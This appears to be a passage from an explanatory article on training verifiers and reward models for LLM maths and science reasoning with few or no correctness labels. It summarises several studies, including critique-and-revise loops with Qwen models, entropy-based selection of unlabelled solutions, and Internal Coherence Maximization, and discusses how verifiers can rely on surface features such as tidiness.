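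Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. The verifier criticised a solution and the generator revised it, repeating until the verifier accepted the solution or they reached 20 rounds. The test used maths problems that the generator had solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts. On the problems it had solved at least once, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. A trained verifier with half as many parameters reached 26.4%.

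The improvement was larger on science questions. Training the verifier raised accuracy from 2.1% to 21.0% on questions the generator had never solved in the initial attempts, and from 11.4% to 42.4% on somewhat easier ones.

These results measure the whole process of criticism and revision, so they don't show directly how well the verifier recognises correct answers. In a separate comparison where both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stopped improving. To isolate the effect of the written feedback, Wu and Raghunathan replaced both verifiers' verdicts with the true ones. The trained verifier's feedback still improved accuracy by 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's.

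The training method mattered too. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and training the student to copy feedback written by the teacher didn't help at all. Wu and Raghunathan suspect that copying fails because the student learns to continue the teacher's text but has to continue its own when it works alone.

A simpler version could show a judge the reference solution while it produces yes/no scores, then train a verifier on those scores without the reference. This would remove errors the judge makes because it can't solve the problem. The judge might still mark down a correct solution for using a different method from the reference. The main limitation is that every training problem needs a reference solution. If a task has no reference solutions, the developer has to train on related problems and hope that the skill carries over.

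### Adding a few correctness labels

A small number of correctness labels can show that a surface feature is unreliable. In a random sample of 200 answers from the tidiness example, about 40 would be wrong but tidy, and about 20 would be correct but untidy. A verifier trained on accurate labels for these answers would make about 60 errors if it relied on tidiness alone. Training would penalize those errors and so favor something better than tidiness, though 200 examples might be too few for the verifier to learn to check the answers.

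*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* tests how well a generator and a verifier can be trained with only 200 labelled maths problems. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The researchers trained the verifier on solutions to the 200 problems, then used the entropy filter described earlier to select from solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems. They trained the generator on the 2,911 solutions that passed and the original 200.

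| Training data for the generator | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 selected solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The selected solutions seem to have helped nearly as much as 2,800 additional labelled problems. But with 500 test problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true benefit could be considerably smaller or larger. The researchers also used 500 labelled validation problems to decide when to stop training. If we count these, the comparison is between 700 and 3,500 labelled problems, a fivefold difference instead of a fifteenfold one.

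Most of the compute goes into writing and scoring solutions to the unlabelled problems, about 97% of which the method discards. With a model this small, that takes relatively little compute. As in Cobbe and colleagues' work, the labels are based only on whether the final answer is correct. A small labelled set may also lack rare but convincing mistakes, which is another reason to label some of the answers that the finished verifier scores highest.

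### Choosing labels that fit together

If a developer has no correctness labels at all, a model can look for a set of labels that fit together instead of judging each answer separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which gives a set of labels the score:

U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

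The constant α sets the balance between the log-probabilities and the penalty for contradictions. The log-probabilities are higher when the model can predict each label from the rest of the set. As with uPRM's joint score, they can be misleadingly high when every answer gets the same label. The penalty discourages this. For example, two solutions to a problem that end in 12 and 15 can't both be correct, although both may be wrong.

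Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. It gives eight randomly chosen examples random labels.
2. It selects another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. This becomes less likely as the search continues.

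Because each label depends on all the others, scoring a set takes many passes through the model. In the largest experiment, the researchers used ICM to label only 6,000 examples. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of a dataset of nearly 400,000 comparisons, and trained a final reward model on the resulting labels. This model chose the better response on RewardBench 75.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. The comparisons concerned helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so the result isn't specifically about correctness.

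ICM requires a description of the task and a rule for recognising contradictions, but neither guarantees that its labels reflect whether solutions are correct. Suppose each problem has one tidy and one untidy solution, with different final answers. Labelling every tidy solution "correct" and every untidy one "incorrect" produces no contradictions, and the model can easily predict each label from the others. If correctness is harder to predict, the tidiness labels will score higher, and a more thorough search will make ICM more likely to find them.

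A developer could reduce this risk by replacing the eight random starting labels with correctness labels and keeping them fixed during the search. If those eight included a tidy wrong solution and an untidy correct one, the tidiness rule would no longer fit every example. The search could still label all the other answers by tidiness, since two exceptions among thousands of answers would have little effect on the score.
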